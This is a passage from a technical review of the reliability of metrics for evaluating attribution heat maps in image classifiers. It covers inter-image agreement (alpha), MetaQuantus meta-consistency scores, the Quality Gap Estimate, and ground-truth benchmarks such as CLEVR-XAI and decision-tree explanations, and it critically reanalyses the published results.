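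Including the edge detector raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, because its rank varied less across images than the ranks of the real methods. Alpha therefore depends partly on which methods the user compares. Adding an obviously weak method can raise it without making the metric better at distinguishing the others.

The average correlation between methods was highest for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first (0.47 to 0.67) and lowest for the single-pixel metric (0.13 to 0.18). A high correlation is not clearly a good sign, because some photographs may lose their label easily whichever pixels are removed, which would raise every method's AOPC on them.

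### Real differences between images

The analogy with raters is imperfect because human raters who mark the same essay should agree, but each photograph comes with its own heat maps. If one method explains frogs better and another explains ships better, even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class. For example, maps of frogs generally had better AOPC scores than other maps when the most relevant pixels were perturbed first, and worse scores when the least relevant were perturbed first.

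Some of the disagreement probably comes from the metric rather than from real differences. Alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.13 when only the replacement colour changed and the photographs and heat maps stayed the same, although the two colours may test slightly different properties.

Repeating a measurement on the same heat map shows more directly how noisy a metric is. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) repeated Sensitivity-n, a metric much like faithfulness correlation that removes random sets of n pixels, 100 times on each of 256 images. The scores were much noisier than those of a new version that removes whole segments of the image, especially for large photographs, where the new version also had a higher alpha. At least for this metric, then, some of the disagreement between images was probably sampling noise that a better design could reduce.

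How much a low alpha matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone choosing a heat map for a single photograph learns almost nothing from other photographs if alpha is 0.04. A benchmark that averages over many photographs can still produce a stable ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of an average over N raters:

reliability of the average = Nα / (1 + (N − 1)α)

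Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes 16 photographs when alpha is 0.37 and 216 when it is 0.04. Tomsett and colleagues had 10,000, and the confidence intervals around their average AOPC scores were very narrow. But rankings based on these averages were opposite for the two removal orders, and more photographs would not resolve that conflict.

### Other networks and other images

Tomsett and colleagues presented their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, and advised users to repeat the tests on their own models and data. The 2022 image study repeated them with 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, and again found low alpha values for most metrics. Agreement was highest on the small greyscale pictures of MNIST and FashionMNIST, and no group of metrics was the most consistent on every dataset. The rankings of methods also differed between datasets. By most metrics,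 DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs but lost to it on most MNIST digits.

Alpha also depends on how the network was trained. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets and compared 12 attribution methods under eight metrics. One version of the training added images masked the way the metrics mask them, and discouraged overconfident predictions. On a dataset of car photographs, this raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that masks the important regions, and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that masks the unimportant regions. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 87.1% to 86.2%. An alpha value therefore describes a metric in combination with a particular network, set of images and set of attribution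 methods.

Gomez and Mouchère also calculated how many images a benchmark needs to produce the same winner with 95% probability. For four methods that perturb the image, the altered training raised alpha by 0.11 on average, but the share of test images needed rose from 70.0% to 75.6%. Rankings from different images can become more consistent overall without making the winner clearer, because they may place the same method last but different methods first.

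Higher alpha values come from Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and assumed that the evidence for the target class lies in its own photographs. Their precision metric is the share of positive attribution that falls there. For eight attribution methods, alpha was as follows:

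| Images in the squares | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar dog breeds | 0.25 | 0.14 |

So low agreement is not inevitable. This metric doesn't alter pixels, so it avoids giving the network unfamiliar inputs. But the networks, methods and images also differ from those of Tomsett and colleagues, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the higher agreement. One of the eight methods, B-cos, needs a specially built network, so the ranking partly compares networks. The best method also changed with the network. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses near one input, had the best average precision on ResNet-50 but only the fifth best on VGG11.

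Fresz and colleagues found little sign that some squares are hard for every method. For cats and cars on ResNet-50, most correlations between methods were close to zero, and the highest was 0.54. They conclude that difficulty depends on the combination of image and method. If so, the best method will sometimes really differ from one photograph to another.

Another of their metrics shows that a high alpha can mean little. It divides the positive attribution on the target photographs by the total absolute attribution there. For the two dog breeds on ResNet-50, its alpha was 0.98 among the four methods that give negative values, although Fresz and colleagues had expected near-random scores because the breeds look so alike. B-cos produces hardly any negative values, so it scores close to 1 on this metric wherever its positive values fall. The scores were probably so consistent across images because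 each method has a typical balance of positive and negative values, which need not depend on whether it finds the right dog. Fresz and colleagues count the higher reliability of such metrics as an advantage over precision, but in this case precision was more informative despite being less consistent.

### Agreement between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether different metrics give high scores to the same heat maps. Each number below is Spearman's ρ between two metrics' scores for the maps of one method. The replacement is the average colour unless the row lists another.

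| Metrics compared | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation vs AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation vs AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most vs least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, random vs average colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

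A good map has a high AOPC in one removal order and a low AOPC in the other, so two metrics that agree about quality should correlate negatively in the third row. This assumes that neither metric's sign was reversed, and Tomsett and colleagues do not mention reversing one. On that reading, the 0.77 for SHAP is strong disagreement. The 2022 team's definitions also make a low value good in one order and a high value good in the other. The team found strong negative correlations between metrics that differ only in removal order, and considered those metrics largely redundant. If neither team reversed a sign, the conflict between removal orders did not carry over to the networks and methods in the 2022 work.

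The last row has the most consistent correlations, yet the replacement colour still changed which method ranked first. This can happen because each correlation is calculated for one method at a time. If random colours raised every SHAP score by 0.1, SHAP's correlation would not change, but SHAP could rank above other methods it had previously trailed. The 2022 work reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 between versions of the same metric with different replacements, and recommends choosing one replacement instead of measuring with many. This reduces computing time, but such correlations can't show that a different replacement would give the same ranking of methods.

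Two metrics may correlate weakly because their scores are noisy or because they measure different properties. If both measured the same property and each had a reliability coefficient of 0.49, random errors alone would limit their correlation to 0.49. There is no reason to expect metrics of different properties to correlate. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that exactly computed metrics can contradict one another supports the second explanation for at least some pairs.

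*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, correlated the metrics' rankings across datasets, models and explanation settings. AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two other metrics agreed strongly, but infidelity showed no correlation with the rest. This may be because infidelity depends on the exact size of the models' predictions and so measures something different.

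The comparison on tabular data in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* reports no alpha values or correlations between metrics, but its averages show a similar split. They cover LIME, a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP, and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output. These are the averages for models with an F1 score, a common measure of classification performance, of 90–95%, on rows of data that every model classified correctly:

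| Method | Single-feature correlation (high is good) | Selectivity (low is good) | Average sensitivity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Average sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. LIME scores best on this metric and worst on the single-feature correlation. This disagreement is not a fault in either metric, because a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

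The disagreement between the other two columns is harder to justify, because both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. Single-feature correlation separates the methods widely, while selectivity barely distinguishes them. Single-feature correlation replaces one feature at a time, much as Feature Ablation does to compute its attributions, and the paper suggests that this similarity inflates Feature Ablation's score. Part of its 0.82 may therefore reflect the shared procedure, and its lead on selectivity is only slight.

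The 2022 work on the image domain uses these tests to choose metrics. It recommends a small pilot study to find metrics with a high alpha and low correlations with one another, so that each adds new information. In its example, it discards every metric with an alpha below 0.3. This removes metrics that are mostly noise, but also some that would give a stable ranking if averaged over enough images. The cutoff would keep the metric that reached 0.98 on the two dog breeds, and a low correlation with the other metrics would count in that metric's favour.

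## Do explanation metrics ignore noise and react to disruption?

When the best-scoring attribution method varies from photograph to photograph, either the metric is noisy or the methods really perform better on some photographs than on others. To separate these causes, one can change a single photograph so slightly that its explanation should stay the same. If the scores still change, differences between photographs cannot be the reason. But a metric that always returned the same score would pass this test, so a second test has to check that scores respond to drastic changes.

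Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a test suite that combines the two tests, to get around the Challenge of Unverifiability. They call ignoring noise "noise resilience" and reacting to disruption "adversary reactivity", or reactivity for short.

### How MetaQuantus works

MetaQuantus changes only the photograph or the network's parameters, then computes new heat maps and scores. Hedström and colleagues call a perturbation minor if the classifier's label stays the same and disruptive if the label changes.

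The input test adds a random number to every pixel. In the example settings, this number lies between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor perturbation and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. The model test multiplies each network parameter by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of 0.001 for a minor perturbation and 2 for a disruptive one. Both tests repeat the perturbation K times, usually five, and then measure two kinds of consistency.

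Intra-consistency (IAC) compares a metric's scores for N images before and after the perturbation:

IAC = (1/K) × Σ p(q̂, q′ₖ), summed over k = 1, …, K

Here q̂ is the list of original scores, q′ₖ is the list after the kth perturbation, and p is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the images' score changes by size and compares the total rank of the rises with the total rank of the falls. p is close to 1 if the two totals balance and close to 0 if nearly all the changes go the same way. A high value is good after a minor perturbation, but a low value is good after a disruptive one, so MetaQuantus uses 1 − IAC for disruptive perturbations.

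Inter-consistency (IEC) looks at L attribution methods on each image:

IEC = 1/(N × L) × Σ Uᵢⱼ, summed over all images i and methods j

After a minor perturbation, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if method j keeps its rank on image i, and 0 otherwise. After a disruptive perturbation, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if the method's score is worse than before, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three methods score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5 on the ship photograph. With faint noise they score 0.75, 0.72 and 0.5. The first two swap places and only the third keeps its rank, so the mean of Uᵢⱼ is 1/3. With heavy noise they score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Two of the three scores have fallen, so the mean is 2/3. MetaQuantus averages the scores over the K repetitions before it makes these comparisons.

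The meta-consistency score (MC) is the average of the four results, with NR for noise resilience and AR for adversary reactivity:

MC = (IAC_NR + IAC_AR + IEC_NR + IEC_AR) / 4

One of the metrics they tested is Pixel-Flipping, which is related to AOPC but measures the area under the curve of the network's output instead of the area over it, so a smaller value is better. On ImageNet, its four results in one test were 0.518, 0.691, 0.707 and 0.574, in the order of the formula, so MC was their mean, 2.490/4 ≈ 0.623. In the other test, the results were 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, so MC was 0.774. The mean of the two MC values is 0.698.

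The 0.774 appears to come from the input test. In the corresponding rows of the results, metrics that check whether a heat map highlights the right object barely react to disruption, and Hedström and colleagues describe this weakness for the input test.

### Ten metrics on four datasets

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five categories. Complexity metrics measure whether a heat map concentrates on a few pixels. Faithfulness metrics compare the map with the network's behaviour. Localisation metrics measure how much of the map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Randomisation metrics check that the map changes when someone scrambles the network's parameters or asks for an explanation of a different class. Robustness metrics check that the map doesn't change when the input changes slightly.

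The test images were 206 photographs from ImageNet, 1,024 each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 384 of the handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. The team compared three attribution methods on ImageNet and six on the other datasets. These are the meta-consistency scores, averaged over the input test and the model test:

| Category | Metric | ImageNet | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Digits on photographs |
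|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.616 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Localisation | Pointing-Game | 0.537 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
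| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.604 | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.697 |

(The value for Pixel-Flipping on FashionMNIST is the mean of its two tests, 0.573 and 0.649. The published average, 0.530, repeats the value for faithfulness correlation.)

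No metric scores close to 1. Robustness and randomisation metrics have the highest averages, and complexity metrics have the lowest. Some differences are too small to matter. On ImageNet, the Local Lipschitz Estimate leads Max-Sensitivity by 0.005, but the standard deviation of each score over repeated runs is about 0.07. According to the software's PyPI page, *MetaQuantus*, results may vary slightly with the random seed, but the overall trends should hold.

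Hedström and colleagues suggest that the robustness and randomisation metrics do well because they already include random perturbations in their calculations. If so, these metrics may lead partly because they resemble the test. Model Parameter Randomisation, for instance, scrambles a network's parameters and compares heat maps, and the model test scrambles the same parameters before the metric runs.

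The localisation metrics hardly react to disruption in the input test. Pointing-Game gives a heat map 1 if its most important pixel lies inside the box and 0 otherwise. On MNIST, where the boxes cover about 35% of the image on average, its four results were 1, 0, 1 and 0, so heavy noise changed nothing. The authors argue that a large box lets almost any heat map score well, and they point to the higher scores for the digits on photographs, where the box covers 25%. But if the rows are matched to the tests correctly, Pointing-Game's improvement on those digits came from the model test. Its two reactivity results in the input test were still only 0.013 and 0.001. Relevance Mass Accuracy, the share of the attribution inside the box, reacted more to noisy inputs on those digits than on MNIST. Box size therefore explains at most part of the problem.

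The faithfulness metrics were weakest at ranking attribution methods consistently. If six methods were ranked at random, each would keep its place one time in six, or 0.167. On MNIST, after minor perturbations that left the label intact, methods kept their place at a rate of 0.190 under faithfulness correlation and about 0.30 under Pixel-Flipping. Faithfulness correlation therefore ranked the methods for a single image almost at random after such a perturbation.

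Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the known sensitivity of faithfulness metrics to their settings. Two other causes seem likely. Both metrics filled the altered pixels with random values, and faithfulness correlation also draws random sets of pixels, so rerunning them would change the scores. A rerun on the untouched photograph would show how much of the instability comes from this sampling. The choice of explanation methods may also have contributed. Saliency is usually the Gradient map without its signs, but the team kept the signs, which would make the two maps nearly identical. IEC counts a swap in rank between two such similar methods as heavily as a swap between two very different ones.

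Despite these results, the authors advise against dropping faithfulness metrics. A complexity metric is simple and stable, but it gives less information about how an explanation relates to the model.

### What the averages conceal

Hedström and colleagues do not raise the following objections, which come from applying the definitions to their published numbers.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a change or whether two sets of scores are equivalent. If the scores for ten images all rise by a tiny amount, the Wilcoxon test gives p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002, because all ten changes go in the same direction. If five scores rise sharply and five fall just as sharply, p is close to 1. MetaQuantus would count the tiny changes as a failure of noise resilience and the large ones as a success.

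Both cases occur in the experiments. On MNIST, the Complexity metric, which computes the entropy of a heat map, kept every ranking after minor perturbations to the model (IEC = 1.000), but its IAC was only 0.009. The scores must have shifted slightly in the same direction, which did not affect the comparison between methods. Faithfulness correlation had an IAC of about 0.5 on the same dataset, but its rankings were close to random. An equivalence test would be more suitable because it checks whether the change is smaller than a margin the user set in advance.

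The p-value also limits how high a good metric can score. If harmless noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their mean is about 0.5. A metric with perfect results on the other three measures would then have an MC of (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. As expected, the published values of IAC after minor perturbations for the two faithfulness metrics, sixteen in all across four datasets and two tests, lie between 0.447 and 0.565, so this quarter of the score provides almost no information about those metrics.

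Metrics with coarse scores can exceed 0.5 on this measure. Pointing-Game returns only 0 or 1, and faint noise rarely moves the top pixel out of the box, so most scores don't change and p stays near 1. Its MC of 0.873 in the model test for digits on photographs is the highest of any metric, partly because its IAC is 0.967. A metric that measured the same property on a finer scale could score lower.

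MC also needs a baseline, and the paper's test of its own framework provides one. The test used two deliberately useless metrics, one of which returned a fixed set of scores whatever happened to the photograph or the network. That metric got 1, 0, 1 and 0, as predicted, and the paper concludes that noise resilience and reactivity complement each other. But those results average 0.5, so this useless metric scored higher than faithfulness correlation did on ImageNet.

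Their other useless metric drew random scores from one distribution before the perturbation and from a very different one afterwards. It clearly failed the noise tests. A simpler random metric would draw from the same distribution throughout. On average, both of its IAC results would be 0.5, disruption would worsen half of its scores, and a third of the ranks would stay the same with three attribution methods.

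| Metric on ImageNet | IAC, minor | IAC, disruptive | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping, input test | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Faithfulness correlation, input test | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Faithfulness correlation, model test | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Max-Sensitivity, input test | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.023 | 0.600 |
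| Fixed scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Random scores (expected) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.458 |

On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation is hard to distinguish from random numbers. It did react to disruption on the other three datasets, where its IAC after disruptive perturbations was at least 0.857. Those test sets were larger, and a Wilcoxon test detects the same change more easily with more images, so the ImageNet results may be partly due to the small sample.

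Max-Sensitivity shows how averaging can hide a failure. This metric perturbs the input slightly, records the largest resulting change in the heat map, and divides it by the size of the input, so a lower score is better. Its IAC of 1.000 after disruption means that heavy noise clearly changed its scores, but its IEC of 0.023 means that the scores got worse in only 2.3% of cases. In nearly all the others, the metric scored the heat map as more robust after the noise had ruined the photograph. Dividing by the size of the input may be the reason, because adding noise makes the input larger and so lowers the score. The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides by the size of the small perturbation instead, and its IEC was 0.498. Max-Sensitivity's MC, which averages four results, is a respectable-looking 0.600 and does not reveal this reversal. It is visible only in the separate results, which Hedström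 and colleagues publish.

Scores from different datasets are also hard to compare because the score expected by chance depends on the number of attribution methods. In the model test, Pixel-Flipping kept 0.707 of the ranks on ImageNet but only 0.299 on MNIST. Chance would give 0.333 on ImageNet, with three methods, and 0.167 on MNIST, with six. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the results are 0.56 and 0.16, which is still a large gap. The authors found that the choice of methods had little influence on MC, but they tested sets of two to four methods, not six.

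### Should a damaged network have worse explanations?

The reactivity test assumes that a heat map gets worse when the network's prediction changes. This is doubtful for faithfulness, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a damaged model.

In the earlier two-feature model, 3a + 2b, the contributions relative to zero are 3 and 6 when a = 1 and b = 3. An attribution with these values has a faithfulness correlation of +1. If a disruption multiplies the first parameter by −1 and the second by 0.25, the model becomes −3a + 0.5b, its output falls from 9 to −1.5, and the contributions become −3 and 1.5. A new attribution with those values describes the disrupted model exactly, so its faithfulness correlation is again +1.

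A sound metric should give both attributions the maximum score, but it would then fail both reactivity measures in MetaQuantus. If its scores also stayed stable after minor perturbations, it would get 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same results as the useless metric with fixed scores.

Hedström and colleagues defend their requirement in an appendix. They don't require disruption to change the ranking of attribution methods, because it might affect all methods equally and leave the ranking intact, and nobody can verify how the methods behave under disruption. Instead, they compare each method's score with its own score before the disruption. They imagine an ideal metric whose scores stay close to each method's true quality, and they assume that this quality varies little and lies near an upper limit. They argue that disruption should change the score, and that a score near its limit can only go down.

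They concede that real scores vary more than this and that the requirement may not always hold. They don't expect metrics to reach 1 on this measure, and they leave the matter to further research. The argument explains why a changed score should be lower, but it assumes that the true quality changes. In the two-feature example, quality is at its upper limit both before and after the damage.

The assumption may often be right for real networks. Attribution methods such as Gradient only approximate a complex network, and they may do so less well once its parameters are scrambled, in which case a lower score would be correct. But without ground truth, a user can't tell whether a score stays high because the metric is unresponsive or because the method still works.

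A metric's score can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. The area that Pixel-Flipping measures depends partly on the network's output before any pixels are replaced. After a disruption, MetaQuantus still explains the originally predicted class, and the network's output for that class has usually fallen. Pixel-Flipping's score could therefore change a great deal even if the heat map were identical. Its IAC of 1.000 in the input test shows only that the scores changed, not that they tracked the explanation's quality.

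### Choosing settings by meta-evaluation

Without correct explanations to compare against, researchers can't choose a metric's settings by maximising accuracy, so Hedström and colleagues proposed maximising MC instead. They tested faithfulness correlation on ImageNet with black, random or average replacement values and sets of 28, 52, 102 or 128 features. They recommended average values with sets of 102 features, which had the highest MC of the twelve combinations.

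The twelve scores were similar. The authors contrast this with earlier work, in which changing the settings of faithfulness metrics made a large difference. The two findings are compatible because MC measures how stable the results are within one setting, while the earlier experiments compared results between settings. As the two-feature example showed, equally stable settings can rank explanations in opposite orders.

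Small differences in MC are also weak grounds for recommending a setting, because the metric's results on this dataset are so close to those of random numbers. Even if all twelve settings were equally good, one would have the best MC by chance. MC can help to reject a setting that makes the scores erratic, but it can't show which of the stable settings is best.

### Do metrics in the same category measure the same thing?

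Tomsett and colleagues found low correlations between faithfulness metrics, which suggested that these metrics don't share a common property. Hedström and colleagues correlated the metrics' results in MetaQuantus, such as 0.518, 0.691, 0.707 and 0.574 for Pixel-Flipping, instead of the scores that the metrics give to heat maps. On every dataset, the average correlation was higher within categories than between them. Hedström and colleagues suggest that their method gives a fuller answer because it covers several aspects of performance, but they note that the correlations varied greatly within each group and call for more research.

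Similar behaviour under noise is not evidence that two metrics measure the same property. Two metrics that each return their own fixed set of random scores would both get 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their profiles would match perfectly even though their scores are unrelated. Conversely, two metrics could measure the same property but have different profiles because one gives precise scores and the other noisy ones. The new results describe behaviour under noise, so they don't undermine the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues reported as evidence about what the metrics measure.

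These profiles seem to reflect the metric rather than one type of network. Hedström and colleagues used convolutional networks in their other experiments, but they repeated the tests on two transformers for four localisation metrics and two complexity metrics. Each metric's profile looked much the same, and Pointing-Game again reacted poorly.

### Satellite images

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, applied MetaQuantus to satellite and aerial images. They work at the Technical University of Berlin and the research institute BIFOLD, as did some of MetaQuantus's authors, but none of them took part in the original work. They used three datasets in which an image can have several labels, such as forest and farmland, and tested ten metrics on five attribution methods and a random baseline. These are the average MC scores over the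 three datasets:

| Category | Metric | MC |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.79 |
| Robustness | Average sensitivity | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.60 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.63 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Iterative Removal of Features | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Estimate | 0.56 |
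| Localisation | Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.52 |
| Localisation | Top-K Intersection | 0.51 |

Robustness metrics again scored highest on average. The two localisation metrics barely beat the 0.5 that a metric with fixed scores would get, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to images filled by a single class. If a forest fills the whole image, its reference map covers every pixel, so any heat map lies entirely inside it and gets a perfect score. Neither faint nor heavy noise can change this score, so the metric passes the noise tests but fails the reactivity tests. The pattern was particularly clear in the dataset with the fewest classes per image.

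Large uniform areas also make faithfulness metrics less reliable. In one image, covering part of a field with a black patch raised the network's score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. Even with most of the image blacked out, the score was 0.38. An explanation can highlight the right area and still do badly on a metric that removes it piece by piece, because the network can recognize the field from the part that remains.

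Klotz and colleagues use this redundancy to explain why the faithfulness metrics did badly on the last reactivity measure. One of these metrics, Iterative Removal of Features, removes whole segments of the image. On one dataset, disruption worsened its scores in only 1% of cases. But its IAC after disruption was 1.0, so the scores had changed. If redundancy had kept them high, the IAC should have been low. This pattern looks more like Max-Sensitivity's on ImageNet, where the scores reacted strongly in the direction that MetaQuantus counts as wrong.

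The Berlin team proposes choosing explanation methods with the metrics that score highest on MC. This is reasonable within a category, at least for excluding erratic metrics, but choosing across categories changes which property the user measures. Someone who switches from a faithfulness metric with an MC of 0.56 to a robustness metric with an MC of 0.79 will learn more reliably which heat maps are stable, but not whether they are faithful. Hedström and colleagues had warned against relying on a single category for this reason.

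### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) tries to make existing metrics more reliable, because the same score can mean different things on different images. A heat map might score 0.4 on a photograph where almost any order of pixels would score equally well, and 0.4 on another where most orders would score far worse.

Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) compares the explanation e with a reversed version that gives the largest attribution to the least important feature, the second largest to the next, and so on:

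QGE = Ψ(e) − Ψ(e reversed)

For the attributions 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4, the reversed version is 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1. If the original scores 0.4 and the reverse scores 0.38, the order of the features hardly matters. If the reverse scores 0.1, the original order is probably much better than average. The calculation needs only two runs of the metric, whereas comparing the original with many random explanations would need one run for each.

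To test this, Eiras-Franco and colleagues used a dataset with ten features and scored all 3,628,800 possible feature orders for several inputs. QGE ranked 85% of explanation pairs in the same order as the original Pixel-Flipping score. Comparing explanations with random ones required more than six random explanations to match this. Eiras-Franco and colleagues also report that QGE makes existing metrics more statistically reliable.

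Subtracting the reversed score may also reduce the problem with Pixel-Flipping's starting level, because both curves begin at the same output. But QGE doesn't simply remove noise from the original metric, since it changes the order of 15% of the pairs. The gain in reliability doesn't show whether the new order is more faithful in those cases, which would require a test of validity.

### Metrics that nobody has tested this way

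MetaQuantus has covered only a small part of the field. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) found more than 400 explanation metrics in 362 sources and grouped them into 41 types. Some researchers use other procedures, as *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) does for Max-Sensitivity and average sensitivity. The original MetaQuantus experiments were limited to image classification, and Hedström and colleagues planned to extend them to tables, text and time series. For models that predict a number instead of a label, researchers would first have to decide how large a change in the prediction counts as disruptive.

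In 2023 the team wrote that the field needed ways to check existing metrics more than it needed a new one. Hedström has since proposed a new metric in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. The paper describes current evaluation methods as fragmented and hard to calibrate, and offers a single criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, that integrates existing perturbation-based evaluations. Shanklin and colleagues proved that metrics can contradict one another even when computed exactly, and when they do, a unified criterion cannot agree with all of them.

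## Can explanations known to be wrong test the metrics?

A metric's scores can stay stable under noise, change under disruption and still favor the less faithful of two explanations. To catch this error directly, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is more faithful. They create such cases by designing the data, the model or the explanations.

### Synthetic scenes with a known relevant object

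*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects on a plain grey surface. A neural network answers questions about each scene, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only one object fits the description, and the software that drew the scene records which pixels belong to it. A good heat map should put most of its relevance on those pixels, and Relevance Mass Accuracy measures the share that falls there.

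The benchmark has 39,761 of these simple questions. On those the network answered correctly, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers, put an average of 85% of its relevance on the target, compared with 43% for gradient × input. These figures rank attribution methods, but the same scenes could test a metric, which should give better scores to maps that concentrate on the target.

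All this assumes that the network relies on the target. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. Restricting the test to these questions raised the accuracy of the three best methods by at most 0.02, which suggests the network also relies on the target for other questions. However, this evidence comes from the same heat maps whose accuracy is being tested. For another 100,000 complex questions, which involve counting or comparing objects, the team found no single way to define the relevant objects and drew up three alternative versions.

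Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that the assumption can fail. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful heat map would leave out the centre, so it would count as incomplete under the designers' answer key.

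Their solution was to set the network's parameters by hand. The network finds the dominant colour in an image by counting pixels. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the detector for the colour (R, G, B) computes

C = max(0, I(r = R) + I(g = G) + I(b = B) − 2)

where each I is 1 if the values match and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only if all three match, and later layers add up the matches. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the output equally, so the correct attribution follows from the design. *XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs synthetic data with models whose mechanisms are fixed in advance.

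Zhang and colleagues then used their network to examine perturbation metrics. They added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and connected them at random to the counting layers, so that replacing a pixel with an unfamiliar colour changed the output unpredictably. Under these conditions, they found the usual perturbation tests of faithfulness unreliable. Because they built this reaction into the network, the experiment can't show how strong it is in ordinary trained networks.

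### Perfect explanations from a decision tree

A decision tree makes a prediction by checking one feature after another, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than a threshold. To explain a tree's prediction for an image, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used the pixels the tree checked. They weighted these pixels by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each step. They consider these explanations perfectly faithful, so a sound metric should give them a perfect score.

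They used two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, and trained one tree on each set to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained. The first set has a black background, so that blacking out pixels creates few unfamiliar images, while the second has backgrounds with varied textures. In each case they trained the tree on 50,000 images and applied four metrics to the other 2,000. These are the average scores:

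| Metric | Perfect score, according to the authors | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

The team concluded that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and blamed unfamiliar images for the worse results on textured backgrounds. (AOPC was in fact slightly better there.)

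The evidence doesn't fully support this verdict, because some of the metrics could not have given a perfect score. The labels lie between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree can only predict averages of its training labels. If the prediction for an image is 0, it can fall by at most 0.92, so even a perfect explanation can't reach an AOPC of 1. The same limits mean the tree's output can never change by more than about 1.83. Infidelity squares the difference between this change and the change estimated from the attribution, so an average of 86 million must come almost entirely from the estimates. The likely cause is that the impurity weights, multiplied by changes in pixel values, are not in the same units as the output.

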